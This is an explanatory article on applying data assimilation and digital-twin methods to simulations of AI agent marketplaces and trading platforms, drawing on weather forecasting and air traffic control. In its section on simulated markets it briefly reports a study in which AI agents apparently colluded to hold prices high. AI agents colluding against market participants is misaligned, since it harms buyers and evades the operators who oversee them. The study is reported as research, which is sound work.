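# Live-calibrated digital twins and data assimilation for deployed AI agent ecosystems

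## Agent ecosystems, simulations and why they drift apart

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions for someone, such as placing an order, booking a flight or answering a message. When many agents work at the same time, they affect one another, the people they serve, and the shops, exchanges and websites they use. Together these form an agent ecosystem. Researchers simulate such ecosystems to find out what could go wrong. But a simulation describes the ecosystem as it was when researchers built the simulation, and the agents, their users and the underlying language models keep changing. One proposed remedy is to stream observations from the ecosystem into the simulation and correct it as it runs. This borrows from weather services, which correct a running forecast with each new batch of measurements, and from engineers, who keep a "digital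 twin" of a particular machine updated to match that machine.

Stock trading already has an ecosystem of this kind. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account, and by late September over 150,000 customers had opened accounts to do so (Robinhood, 2026). The company then put agents inside its app for millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Agents carry out nearly 30 million actions a day on the platform, according to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That is roughly 200 a day for each of those early accounts, though an action need not be a trade, and the in-app agents by default ask the customer to approve each order.

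Shopping agents are growing fast from a very small base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a page of live data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, puts agent-placed orders around Black Friday 2026 at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter does not give the underlying count, but other figures suggest it is small. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. It also describes a trial in which Visa had 22 agents shop for everyday items, and only 57% of their trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

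### Why simulate an agent ecosystem

Testing agents one at a time misses the effects of their interactions. An agent that sells when the price falls may be serving its owner sensibly, but several hundred of them selling within the same few minutes push the price down further and trigger more sales by each other. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how language models trade a single position, then let hundreds of agents that decide the same way trade in a simulated market. With 400 agents that sell on falling prices, a crash the size of the 2010 Flash Crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the language model removed the effect. A regulator would like to know both results in advance, but how far they apply to a real exchange depends on how much of the trading there is done by such agents, and on whether they still sell on falling prices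 after the next model update.

Crowding is a related worry. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, warns that many agents could adopt the same strategy because their training data and reasoning are similar, and might then all abandon it at once. It calls for simulation research on this before deployment. The survey came out in May 2026, the month Robinhood opened its platform to agents.

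Simulations have produced opposite results on prices. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents in a simulated market sometimes let prices fall and sometimes held them high or kept raising them, which the researchers read as a sign of collusion. One set of prompts produced a single collusive case. Both outcomes may well be possible in a real marketplace, and simulations alone can't show which to expect in a given one. *Agentic Trading* accordingly treats simulation as a source of hypotheses. A simulation can forecast a particular marketplace only if it is tied to data from that marketplace.

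### State, parameter and structure

These simulations are agent-based models, which represent each individual and its rules and let the behaviour of the whole arise from their interactions. The term is older than AI agents. *Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics* (Malleson, Birkin and colleagues, 2022) mostly reviews work in which the agents stand for people moving around a city.

An invented example will help to keep the parts of such a model apart. Take an online marketplace with 10,000 buying agents. In each round, perhaps every few minutes, an agent either buys or holds off in the hope of a lower price. Before deciding, it sees what one other agent, chosen at random, did in the previous round, and it does the same unless a price change tips it the other way. For modest price changes, the share of agents holding off then follows a simple equation:

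*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *b* · Δ*p*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the share holding off in round *t*, Δ*p*ₜ is the latest price change in percent, and *ε*ₜ is chance.

The **state** is what is true of the system at one moment, in this case *w*. The marketplace's operator cannot see it directly. An agent that bought nothing may be holding off or may have nothing to buy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real agents also have hidden states, because they carry memories and beliefs between sessions that shape their later orders.

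A **parameter** is a number that governs how the state changes. Here it is *b*, the agents' sensitivity to price. If *b* is 0.02, a 1% price rise makes 2 more agents in every 100 hold off.

The **structure** is the form of the rule the agents follow. They copy each other and respond to price changes, and nothing else affects what they do. In this marketplace, the rule comes from the language model the agents run on.

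### How the simulation and the marketplace part ways

Even a simulation that starts out perfect, with 30% of agents holding off, the right *b* and the right rule, will drift away from the real system, because random variation differs between the two. Language-model agents do vary in this way, and Ren and colleagues note that their decisions do not reliably repeat even on identical inputs. If the 10,000 agents decided independently, the effect would be negligible, since the number holding off would typically differ from the expected 3,000 by about 46, and this gap would not grow with time. When agents copy one another, however, each round starts from where the previous one ended, so the small errors accumulate. After 100 rounds with no price change, the real number has typically moved about 460 agents from its starting point, and the simulated number has independently moved about as far.

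State drift matters most where agents influence one another, and the strength of that influence varies between ecosystems. Moltbook, a discussion site on which only AI agents post, is the largest public case. Meta bought it in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapt to the agents they talk to, which would keep state drift there small. Market participants influence one another more strongly, because every trade can move a price that everyone else sees.

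Simulation parameters can become outdated. Suppose users come to expect more bargains and tell their agents to be choosier, so the true *b* rises from 0.02 to 0.03 while the simulation keeps the old value. The error doesn't show while prices are stable. If prices then rise by 5%, the simulation predicts that the share holding off will go from 30% to 40%, but it actually reaches 45%, leaving 500 fewer buyers than predicted. An outdated parameter can go unnoticed until the event the model was built to forecast. Moltbook shows how quickly such numbers can change. Li and colleagues describe an early burst in which daily posts climbed into the tens of thousands and many new posters joined, followed by a much steadier phase with far fewer newcomers. A simulation using the arrival rate from the burst would have badly overestimated later growth.

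Finally, the rule itself can change. For example, the vendor might replace the language model overnight with one that ignores small price movements and waits for the next sale date it can find on the seller's site. Setting *b* to zero takes price out of the equation, but no value of *b* will make the share climb in the week before a sale and collapse on the morning it starts, because the equation has no term for dates. The model can change without the user doing anything. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update the models they host, so the model a firm validated may not be the one now running.

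New entrants can change the structure as well. Agents check out either through a protocol the shop offers or by using its ordinary web pages as a person would. Ordinary pages handled 15% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80% eleven weeks later. In between, Meta launched Muse, a shopping agent that uses ordinary pages and was placing 53% of all agent orders by late November. A model that included both routes could represent this shift as a large change in one parameter, but a model with only the protocol route could not represent it by changing any parameter. Whether a change counts as an aged parameter or a changed structure therefore depends partly on what the modeller included.

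Models of people have the same problem. Malleson and colleagues describe a simulation of daily movement in the English town of Otley, which researchers checked against sensors that count nearby mobile phones. When the model included only commuters, the simulated counts were far too low. Adding retired people brought the counts closer, but someone first had to notice that this group was missing.

### Which errors calibration can repair

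Calibration means choosing parameters so that a model's output matches observed data. Most modellers calibrate once, on historical data, and then run the model forward, though some recalibrate as new data arrive. Data assimilation repeatedly combines the running model's forecast with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, to correct the model's state and sometimes its parameters. Malleson and colleagues argue that when a running model has diverged from the world, adjusting its parameters does not help, because the state is what needs updating.

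| Procedure | Drifted state | Aged parameters | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off calibration | No | No: it sets them once, and they age from then on | No |
| Repeated recalibration | No | Yes, after a delay | No |
| Data assimilation | Yes | Sometimes | No |

Recalibration can even make forecasts worse when the error is in the simulation's state. In the marketplace example, with *b* truly at 0.02, prices rise by 5% over 100 rounds and the simulation predicts 40% holding off. The real share has drifted up another 5 points by chance, an ordinary amount over that many rounds, and a survey of users measures it at 45%. An analyst who can adjust only *b* will conclude that it must be 0.03. This builds the one-time drift into *b* and permanently biases the model, so at the next 5% price rise it predicts a jump from 45% to 60%, when the right forecast is 55%. Data assimilation would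 have moved the simulated share towards 45% and, with sensible weights, left *b* mostly unchanged.

None of these procedures works when the system's structure changes, though data assimilation can hide the failure for a while. After the overnight model swap, each new observation would move the simulated share closer to the true value, but the outdated rule would make it drift away again before the next observation. The operator would therefore have a reasonably accurate estimate of the marketplace's current state but a poor forecast for the morning of the sale.

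### Live simulations

Samarth Swarup and Henning Mortveit of the University of Virginia made the general proposal in *Live Simulations* (2020), before language-model agents existed. They used the name for large agent-based simulations that are coupled to real-time data feeds and can project forward from current conditions. They submitted the paper to a conference track for speculative ideas and called the proposal "well beyond the state of the art".

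Disaster response is the least difficult of the proposed applications. When a hurricane strikes, responders would start a simulation, feed it flood levels and people's locations, and have it keep generating scenarios for the next hours or days to guide evacuations. Epidemics are harder because no sensor detects who is infected, so modellers have to infer it from sparse and slow laboratory tests. Simulations were widely used in the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, but people still set up the runs and their starting conditions by hand. Social behaviour is the hardest, because a single simulation has to cover posts made in seconds, opinions that spread over hours or days, and movements that can take months or years. One person may also hold several accounts and behave differently offline.

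A marketplace of AI agents shares the worst features of the harder cases. An agent's intention to wait matters most but is as hard to see as an infection, and one user may run several agents. However, software can record its own actions in far more detail than people report theirs. Swarup and Mortveit also suggest that a live simulation could request new data wherever its estimates are weakest, and querying a sample of software agents should cost less than sending drones over a flooded town. They consider privacy a serious obstacle, since removing names from personal data does not make it anonymous. They also want a simulation to be adequate for a particular use rather than to cover everything.

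Searches of the research literature and the web up to early December 2026 found no live simulation of an open population of AI agents, meaning a population that new agents can join at any time. These searches cover only published work, so a company that holds the data could be running such a simulation privately.

Several projects provide part of what a digital twin of an agent ecosystem needs. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates buying and selling agents from end to end, but with synthetic consumers and businesses. Moltbook has a real population of agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents there, whereas Li and colleagues put the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million. A modeller would have to decide whether to simulate the active or the registered population before calibrating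 anything else.

The closest match is an air traffic control simulation described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). The simulation draws on historical and live data from the air traffic service NATS and is used to train and test AI controllers. The aircraft it models follow set procedures, so they behave in a much more orderly way than agents in a marketplace open to all. Even so, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a companion paper on how far to trust the simulation, lists live data assimilation as a feature the team still expects to add.

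## How weather forecasting corrects a running model with observations

Weather services have corrected running simulations with measurements for decades. Small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere, so an uncorrected simulation soon stops resembling the actual weather. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues write in *From space to forecast* that without data assimilation, forecasts would be little better than the local climate average. Measurements alone would not be enough either. In *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2017) put the state of a weather model at about a billion numbers and the available observations at about ten million. The model has to fill in the rest by carrying information from places with instruments to places without them.

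### Forecast and update

Assimilation alternates between two steps. Both work on a probability distribution over the states the system could be in, rather than on a single best guess. Write *x*ₜ for the state at time *t* and *y*ₜ for the observation made at that time. The forecast step is

*p*(*x*ₜ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) = ∫ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) · *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) d*x*ₜ₋₁

In words, take every state the system might have been in, work out where the model could carry each one, and add up the results, weighted by probability. The update step then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation:

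*p*(*x*ₜ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ) · *p*(*x*ₜ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁)

A state becomes more probable if it would have made the actual observation likely. The next forecast starts from the updated probabilities, and the cycle repeats. Statisticians call this Bayesian filtering.

The equations assume that the next state depends only on the current one, and that errors in successive observations are independent. An agent that remembers last week's prices violates the first assumption unless the state includes its memory.

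No computer can carry out these two steps exactly for a billion variables. Most practical methods therefore assume that the errors follow a bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. If the model is also linear, the two steps reduce to a few lines of arithmetic called the Kalman filter.

### The update with one variable

Return to the marketplace of 10,000 buying agents. The simulation forecasts that 60% of them are holding off, with an error variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A survey of users puts the share at 50%, with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the sampling error of a survey of 600 users. Let *f* be the forecast, *P* its error variance, *y* the observation and *R* the observation's error variance. The gain *K* is the weight that the observation receives:

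*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8

corrected estimate = *f* + *K* · (*y* − *f*) = 60 + 0.8 × (50 − 60) = 52

corrected variance = (1 − *K*) · *P* = 0.2 × 16 = 3.2

The estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the forecast to the survey because the survey is more reliable. The corrected estimate also has a lower variance than either input, so even a poor forecast makes the result more precise than a good survey alone.

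The uncertainty then grows again. With prices flat, the agents' copying of one another adds about 0.25 to the variance each round, so the variance is back to 16 after about 50 rounds. If the operator repeats the survey every 50 rounds, the gain stays at about 0.8. More frequent surveys would lower the gain because the variance would have less time to grow between them.

The operator has to supply both variances, and an error in either one affects the estimate. If the operator greatly overestimates the simulation's accuracy and gives it a variance of 1, the gain drops to 0.2 and the estimate only moves from 60% to 58%. Observations can also be biased. If users whose agents are waiting tend to ignore the survey, so that its result is 5 points too low, a gain of 0.8 makes the estimate 4 points too low. The calculated variance is still 3.2, so the operator can't tell from the output that the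 estimate is biased.

### Correcting what nobody observes

With many variables, the variance becomes a matrix that also holds covariances, which measure how far the errors in two quantities rise and fall together. The gain becomes a matrix too:

**K** = **P** **H**ᵀ (**H** **P** **H**ᵀ + **R**)⁻¹

The new symbol **H** is the observation operator, which converts a model state into the readings the instruments would give if that state were true. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature, so a weather service calculates the radiation its simulated atmosphere would emit and compares that with the satellite's reading. In the marketplace, an observation operator would convert the simulated share of agents holding off into an expected number of orders.

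*Assimilation of Data for Dynamic Digital Twins by Learning Covariance Information* (Çağlar, Altıntaş and de Callafon, 2025) gives a more intuitive reading of the formula. The gain for any quantity, observed or not, is the covariance between its error and the error in the predicted observation, divided by the variance of that second error.

Suppose many of the agents also shop at a rival marketplace that shares no data. In the simulation, the errors in the share of agents holding off at each marketplace have a covariance of 8, so the gain for the rival's share is 8 / (16 + 4) = 0.4. The survey came in 10 points below the forecast, so the operator lowers the estimate for the rival by 4 points without observing any of its customers. Weather services use the same method to correct their estimates of the air over oceans with few instruments. The method works only if the simulation correctly represents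 how the two errors are related.

Parameters can be corrected in the same way by treating them as additional unobserved variables in the state. Suppose the operator estimates *b*, the agents' sensitivity to price, at 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the model forecast that a 5% price rise would increase the share of agents holding off from 50% to 60%. Runs with a higher *b* forecast a higher share, so the errors in *b* and the share have a positive covariance. The survey result of 50% therefore lowers the estimate of *b* from 0.02 to about 0.014 as well as lowering the estimated share to 52%. If prices had been flat, *b* would not have affected the forecast, the covariance would have been zero, and the survey would have corrected only the share.

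The operator can add *b* to the state because the equation contains it, but corrections of this kind cannot supply a missing term, such as one for sale dates.

### Three ways to do it at scale

A full covariance matrix for a billion variables has a billion billion entries. The **ensemble Kalman filter** avoids storing it by estimating covariances from a modest number of parallel runs:

1. Start with perhaps 100 runs, whose states differ by about as much as the operator is unsure of the true state.
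2. Run each one forward to the time of the next observation, with its own random variation.
3. Calculate the variances and covariances across the runs, and from them the gain.
4. Give each run its own copy of the observation, with a random error of the size the instrument makes, and move the run towards that copy by the gain.

Without the random errors in step 4, all runs would move towards the same number and the ensemble would become too narrow.

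Carrassi and colleagues report that about 100 runs are enough in many applications. Çağlar and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for every measured quantity, which would mean 100 million runs for a weather service. Weather services need far fewer because they use two fixes.

Localisation limits the effect of chance correlations. Among 100 runs, two unrelated quantities will typically show a correlation of about 0.1, so a temperature reading in Lisbon would slightly alter the simulated wind over Tokyo. These small errors add up over millions of observations, so modellers shrink covariances towards zero as the distance between two places grows. Inflation counters overconfidence, which arises because the runs tend to lie too close together after each cycle. Modellers push them apart by multiplying each run's distance from the mean by a number slightly above 1. Carrassi and colleagues write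 that in large geophysical systems the filter almost always fails without such measures.

Localisation would be harder for AI agents, because physical distance is a poor guide to which of them behave alike. Two agents on opposite sides of the world may act identically because they run on the same language model. A modeller would need another measure of closeness, perhaps whether agents share a model or sellers. Without localisation, the filter makes each corrected run by blending the forecast runs, so if none of them contains a rush to buy on sale day, the correction cannot produce one.

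**4D-Var**, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation, looks for the starting state whose simulated path best fits all the observations in a time window. For one variable it minimises

*J*(*x*₀) = (*x*₀ − *f*₀)² / 2*P* + Σₜ (*y*ₜ − *H*(*x*ₜ))² / 2*R*

where *f*₀ is the earlier forecast of the starting state and *x*ₜ is where the model goes from *x*₀. The first term penalises departures from that forecast, and the second penalises misses. With flat prices, a forecast of 60% and surveys of 50% in the morning and 54% in the evening, the best starting share is about 53%. If the morning survey were the only one, the answer would be 52%, the same as with the Kalman update.

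Finding the minimum in a large model requires calculating how a small change in the starting state would alter every later misfit. A second program, the adjoint, does this by working backwards through the model, but it is laborious to write by hand. *ADDA* (Frion, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) presents software that derives the adjoint automatically for models whose equations a computer can differentiate. A simulated agent's choice to either buy or hold off needs some smoothing before it can be differentiated.

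The basic version of 4D-Var also assumes that the model is perfect over the window. A "weak-constraint" version allows for model error but penalizes it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used this version to remove persistent temperature errors high in the atmosphere.

The **particle filter** drops the bell-curve assumption. It leaves the runs where they are and weights each by how likely the observation would be if that run were correct, then copies the heavily weighted runs and discards the rest. If the survey reads 50% with a standard deviation of 2, a run at 52% gets about 55 times the weight of a run at 56%. This suits a marketplace that switches between two states, with nearly everyone buying or nearly everyone waiting, because a Kalman update may well produce an average of the two that hardly ever occurs. However, the weights multiply across observations.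 With thousands of independent measurements, one run ends up with almost all the weight, so the ensemble is effectively a single run. Frion and colleagues give this as the reason geoscientists make little use of particle filters. The method is more useful to researchers who simulate individual people.

### A day at ECMWF

ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which around 60 million pass quality control and are available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani and colleagues. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. The centre introduced 4D-Var in 1997 with a 6-hour window and later extended it to 12 hours, according to ECMWF's account of its first fifty years of assimilation. Meteorologists call the corrected state the analysis. Alongside the main analysis, the centre runs several more with slightly altered observations and model states. The spread among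 them shows where the forecast is least certain that day, and the main analysis gives observations more weight there. *HealDA* (2026), which describes a neural network that does assimilation, reports that these extra analyses take about an hour on roughly 1,800 computing nodes.

The centre uses the analyses to start an ensemble of 50 forecasts that run 15 days ahead. *MAUSAM* (2025) uses this ensemble as a benchmark for AI models. ECMWF (2025) also lists a daily ensemble of 100 forecasts for longer ranges.

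Waiting for late data makes the analysis more accurate but delays the forecast. In 2019 ECMWF described using two runs to handle this. One stopped accepting data an hour after the window closed, so that forecasts could go out early. The other waited four hours and took in many more observations, which gave a more accurate analysis. The centre has since begun to let new observations in while 4D-Var is still running, so only the last of its four rounds of fitting has to wait for the newest data. Even so, under ECMWF's schedule for May 2026, the midnight analysis reaches users at 05:40. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that the latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. That is acceptable for weather systems that last for days, but a marketplace with a round every few minutes would go through more than a hundred rounds in the same time.

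Forecasts have improved slowly and steadily. A standard measure is how many days ahead the forecast pattern of high and low pressure, about 5 km up, still closely matches the real one (a correlation of at least 85%). For ECMWF's main model, this rose from 5 days in 2002 to 6.3 days in 2022, or 0.65 days per decade. Forecasts from a system whose model and assimilation method stayed fixed while the observations improved gained only 0.2 days per decade. ECMWF therefore attributes the other 0.45 to better models and better assimilation, though it calls this split approximate. It attributes most of a marked jump between 2018 and 2020 to letting observations in during the run, which needed no new instruments.

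### Forecasts from neural networks

Neural networks now do part of this work. ECMWF's network, AIFS, was trained on decades of past analyses and has been in operation since 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beats the physics-based model on the vast majority of variables and lead times. Its advantage is smaller near the ground. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two at weather stations and found that the physics model's raw forecasts were better in all three regions at every lead time, but that AIFS was better in the tropics after statistical corrections to both. ECMWF runs both models and upgraded them together on 12 May 2026.

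AIFS replaces the forecast step but not the update. Like most learned weather models, it is trained on analyses and starts from one, as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out, so it still depends on conventional assimilation. Google's WeatherNext 3, also in operation, depends on it less because it supplements the analyses with raw satellite images that are only about an hour old. This lets it produce a new 64-member ensemble every hour. Rasp and colleagues find that the fresher data help most in the first hours of a forecast and with fast-changing quantities such as rain.

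ECMWF is also trying to forecast without analyses. Its experimental GraphDOP network predicts future observations from 12 hours of raw observations. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphDOP's temperature forecasts near the ground start with an error of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the physics model, and stay more accurate until day 4. Higher up, the two are equally accurate for about a day, then the physics model is better. These scores are for June 2022, with the physics model run at the same reduced resolution, and GraphDOP does worse in winter. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that a significant gap remains between observation-only systems and operational ones.

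Nobody has equations of motion for a marketplace of agents, so learning its behaviour directly from logs is attractive. WeatherNext 3 learned from analyses going back to 1959, and the physics of the atmosphere stayed the same throughout that period. Logs of agents' behaviour, however, lose much of their value as training data when the language model behind the agents changes.

### Which conditions agents could meet

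Agents are therefore least likely to meet the condition of stable laws. ECMWF could add 1.3 days of forecast skill over twenty years because each improvement to its weather model stayed valid, but the rules for agents hold only until the next update to the AI model. Weather services have a small version of this problem, because an ECMWF upgrade changes the analyses that other people's models start from. Test data from the new version were available for almost four months before the May 2026 upgrade, and Google's team used them to train WeatherNext 3. AI vendors could offer something similar by running a new model alongside the old one before the switch.

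Dense observations should be easier to get for agents than for the atmosphere, since software can record everything it does. The records would need a common format and a more reliable source to check them against, and they would still leave out intentions. In the UK Met Office's global system, satellites supply 90–95% of the observations, but conventional instruments such as weather balloons account for about 20% of the effect on forecasts and serve as a reference for the rest (UK Met Office, 2025). A small, carefully run survey of users could serve as a reference for a marketplace's logs, provided it does not share their biases.

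Sharing observations depends more on institutions than on technology. The European satellite agency EUMETSAT launched a satellite on 7 November 2018 and had good data from one of its instruments by 13 November. ECMWF assessed the quality of the data within days. Weather services share data like this because each of them forecasts better with the others' observations. AI companies and marketplaces compete, and their logs contain private information about users, so they would need a strong incentive or a legal duty to share theirs.

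Every weather forecast can be compared with the actual weather within days, and researchers rerun forecasts without a given type of observation to measure how much those observations contributed. A marketplace that forecasts the next hour's orders could check its forecasts 24 times a day. These checks would be little help in judging forecasts of crashes, which happen too rarely for scoring. Weather services have the same difficulty with extreme storms.

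Finally, forecasting an agent ecosystem can change how the agents behave, whereas forecasting the weather does not change the weather. If a marketplace announces that half the agents are waiting for a lower price, sellers may cut prices and the agents may stop waiting. An operator could keep its forecasts private, but any decision based on them would still affect the agents.

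## What makes a simulation a digital twin

The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010 to describe a simulation that would follow an individual vehicle through its working life. Engineers and researchers now apply it to factories, cities, hospital patients and much else, often loosely. Whether a model of an agent ecosystem could qualify depends mostly on whether its results lead to changes in the real system.

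### Two definitions

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as "a set of virtual information constructs", in practice one or more computer models with their data, that meets five conditions:

- It mimics the "structure, context, and behavior" of a system, which may be "natural, engineered, or social".
- Data from that system update it dynamically.
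- It can make predictions that go beyond the data.
- It informs decisions "that realize value".
- Information flows in both directions between the model and the system.

The committee adapted an aerospace definition, replacing the word "asset" with wording that includes social systems, so a population of agents can qualify. The two-way flow can be slow, and people may carry out any part of it. A hospital, for example, might update the twin of a tumour only after each scan. The return flow can also consist of changes to the sensors, with no change to the system itself. A weather service meets this condition when it sends an aircraft to take measurements where its forecast is least certain, as does a marketplace operator that surveys extra users where its predictions are least certain.

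Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, defined the term more strictly, by which data flows are automatic. In a **digital model**, people transfer any data by hand. In a **digital shadow**, data flow automatically from the real system to the model but not back. In a **digital twin**, data flow automatically both ways. Their review of the manufacturing literature found few publications about twins in this sense and more about models and shadows.

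The two definitions differ on whether a person can be part of the loop. If an engineer reads a forecast and orders a repair, the loop is closed under the National Academies' definition but not under Kritzinger and Karner's. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) uses two extra levels between shadow and twin, for systems in which a person supervises the action or carries it out. Of the 22 projects it surveyed, 3 were at those levels and 16 were fully autonomous. But half of the 22 dealt with communication networks, where software can apply a model's instructions directly. A regulator would probably want a person to decide before a simulation halts a market, so the intermediate levels are a more realistic aim for agent ecosystems.

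A system that acts automatically is a digital twin only if it also keeps a model of what it acts on. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating, so information flows both ways, but it keeps no model of the building. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) excludes such controllers for this reason. An exchange rule that stops trading after a 10% fall would be excluded too.

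### One aircraft through the loop

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Airframe Digital Twin programme shows what the full loop is for. It aims to keep military aircraft structurally safe with less time in the hangar, by giving each aircraft its own maintenance plan. The National Academies reported in 2024 that significant gaps remained before the US military could adopt it. With invented numbers, one cycle would go like this:

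1. **Sensor.** Gauges and flight logs record how hard this aircraft has been flown. The last inspection found a 2 mm crack in a wing part, which mechanics must replace before the crack reaches 5 mm.
2. **Update.** The design model assumed that the crack would grow by 0.1 mm every 100 flight hours. The recorded loads are heavier than expected, so the estimate rises to 0.15 mm.
3. **Prediction.** At a steady rate, the crack will reach the limit after 2,000 hours instead of 3,000.
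4. **Action.** The operator inspects at half the predicted remaining life, so the next inspection moves from 1,500 hours to 1,000.

The model predicts a 3.5 mm crack at that inspection, and the mechanics' measurement starts the next cycle. If they replace the part, someone has to record the replacement in the model, or it will keep predicting growth in a crack that no longer exists.

Data assimilation covers the first two steps and supplies the starting point for the third. The National Academies point out that data assimilation has no interface for decisions, including measures of risk. In this example, the rule of inspecting at half the predicted life comes from a judgement that a missed crack is far worse than an early inspection. A marketplace operator would similarly need to judge how many false alarms to accept for each crash prevented.

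### Checking a model that keeps changing

Three kinds of checks apply to any serious simulation. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be and which sources of error contribute most.

In the marketplace of 10,000 buying agents, verification would catch a bug that counts some waiting agents twice. Validation would compare forecast orders with actual orders. Uncertainty quantification would include checking the operator's reported uncertainty. If the operator reports that 60% of agents are holding off, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the true share should lie between 56% and 64% about two-thirds of the time.

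Modellers traditionally do most of this before they put a simulation to use. The National Academies conclude that it has to continue for as long as a digital twin is in use, because the real system ages, sensors and data sources change, users ask new questions, and every update alters the twin's model. A major change to the real system may require modellers to redefine and rebuild much of the twin. For a twin of AI agents, an overnight swap of the agents' underlying model would be such a change. A new use also needs its own validation, because a twin that forecasts hourly orders well may not predict the effects of a new fee.

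The committee also found that publicity about digital twins went beyond the evidence that they work. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute in London, told the committee in 2022 that evidence of success was "seriously lacking". The institute has since helped build a twin with unusually detailed published evidence.

### The twin of UK airspace

The institute developed this simulation with NATS and the University of Exeter to train AI air traffic controllers. It covers the upper airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, the simulation's archive holds over 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every 6 seconds, flight plans, and controllers' instructions. A live feed supplies current traffic.

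The twin predicts an aircraft's path starting from BADA, a standard model that uses energy equations to calculate one climb or descent profile for each aircraft type. Real aircraft of the same type differ in weight, airline procedures and pilots' timing, so the team reduced the variation in past flights to a few numbers per flight and fitted a probability distribution to them. The twin samples each simulated aircraft's speed, thrust and drag from this distribution, and the energy equations keep the resulting path physically plausible.

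The published tests focus on Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft type in this airspace, during descent, which is their hardest phase of flight to predict. Over one week of traffic from July 2019, the twin's most likely path had an average airspeed error of 17 knots, 27% lower than BADA's 23 knots. Its error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009. The twin's random variation was also fairly realistic. The distributions of simulated and real descent times were about 32 seconds apart on average.

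In another test, the team reproduced 31 exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers. Average errors stayed well below the limits instructors suggested, which were 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways. But the twin was imitating the college's simulator, so the result is evidence about training and not real flights.

Both tests took the controllers' instructions from the record, so they measured how well the twin predicts an aircraft's response to a human decision, not how well it predicts the decision. A twin of a marketplace would have to predict the decisions themselves, because its operator mainly wants to know whether agents will buy or wait. The airspace team suggests adding AI controllers that behave like human ones, which would produce a twin of air traffic control as a whole. The team's rules-based agent is getting closer to human standards. Assessors rated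 it unsatisfactory on all four competencies in January 2025, but satisfactory on three in August.

#### The argument for its fidelity

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* sets out an assurance case for the twin, a structured argument of a kind that engineers have long used for safety-critical systems. At the top is the claim that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Below it are four lines of argument, each of which depends on the one before:

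1. The stored data match the real world.
2. The twin's replay of past traffic matches the stored data.
3. The predicted paths match the replay.
4. The AI agents trained in the twin are accurate and realistic too.

Each line of argument divides into narrower claims, and each claim needs evidence and a written record of its assumptions. This separation helps locate errors. For example, the records sometimes list the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Without the first line, the team might have blamed the prediction model. Instead, it used radar data to measure how long pilots waited and relabelled the instructions.

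The framework also calls for an alert when live data arrive late or fall outside the conditions the twin has been checked for, so that an AI agent could hand back control. A marketplace twin could use a similar alert when an unfamiliar language model appears in its logs. The team does not yet claim to have completed the case. Regulators have not published detailed standards for such twins, and it is unclear whether they should approve a twin and its AI agents separately or together.

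The system is at most a digital shadow by Kritzinger and Karner's levels. In the planned live trials that Aerospace America describes, the AI agent will instruct only simulated aircraft while human controllers direct the real ones. Live radar updates each aircraft's position but not the model of its performance, so the twin makes the same range of predictions for a heavily loaded 737 as for a light one. The twin does inform decisions about people, since NATS uses it to assess applicants for controller jobs.

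### Hard cases

| Case | Predicts? | Updated from the real system? | Leads to action on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace simulation calibrated once | Yes | No | Possibly | Digital model |
| Live dashboard of agents' orders | No | Yes | Yes | Monitoring |
| Replay of logged agent posts | No | No | No | Recording |
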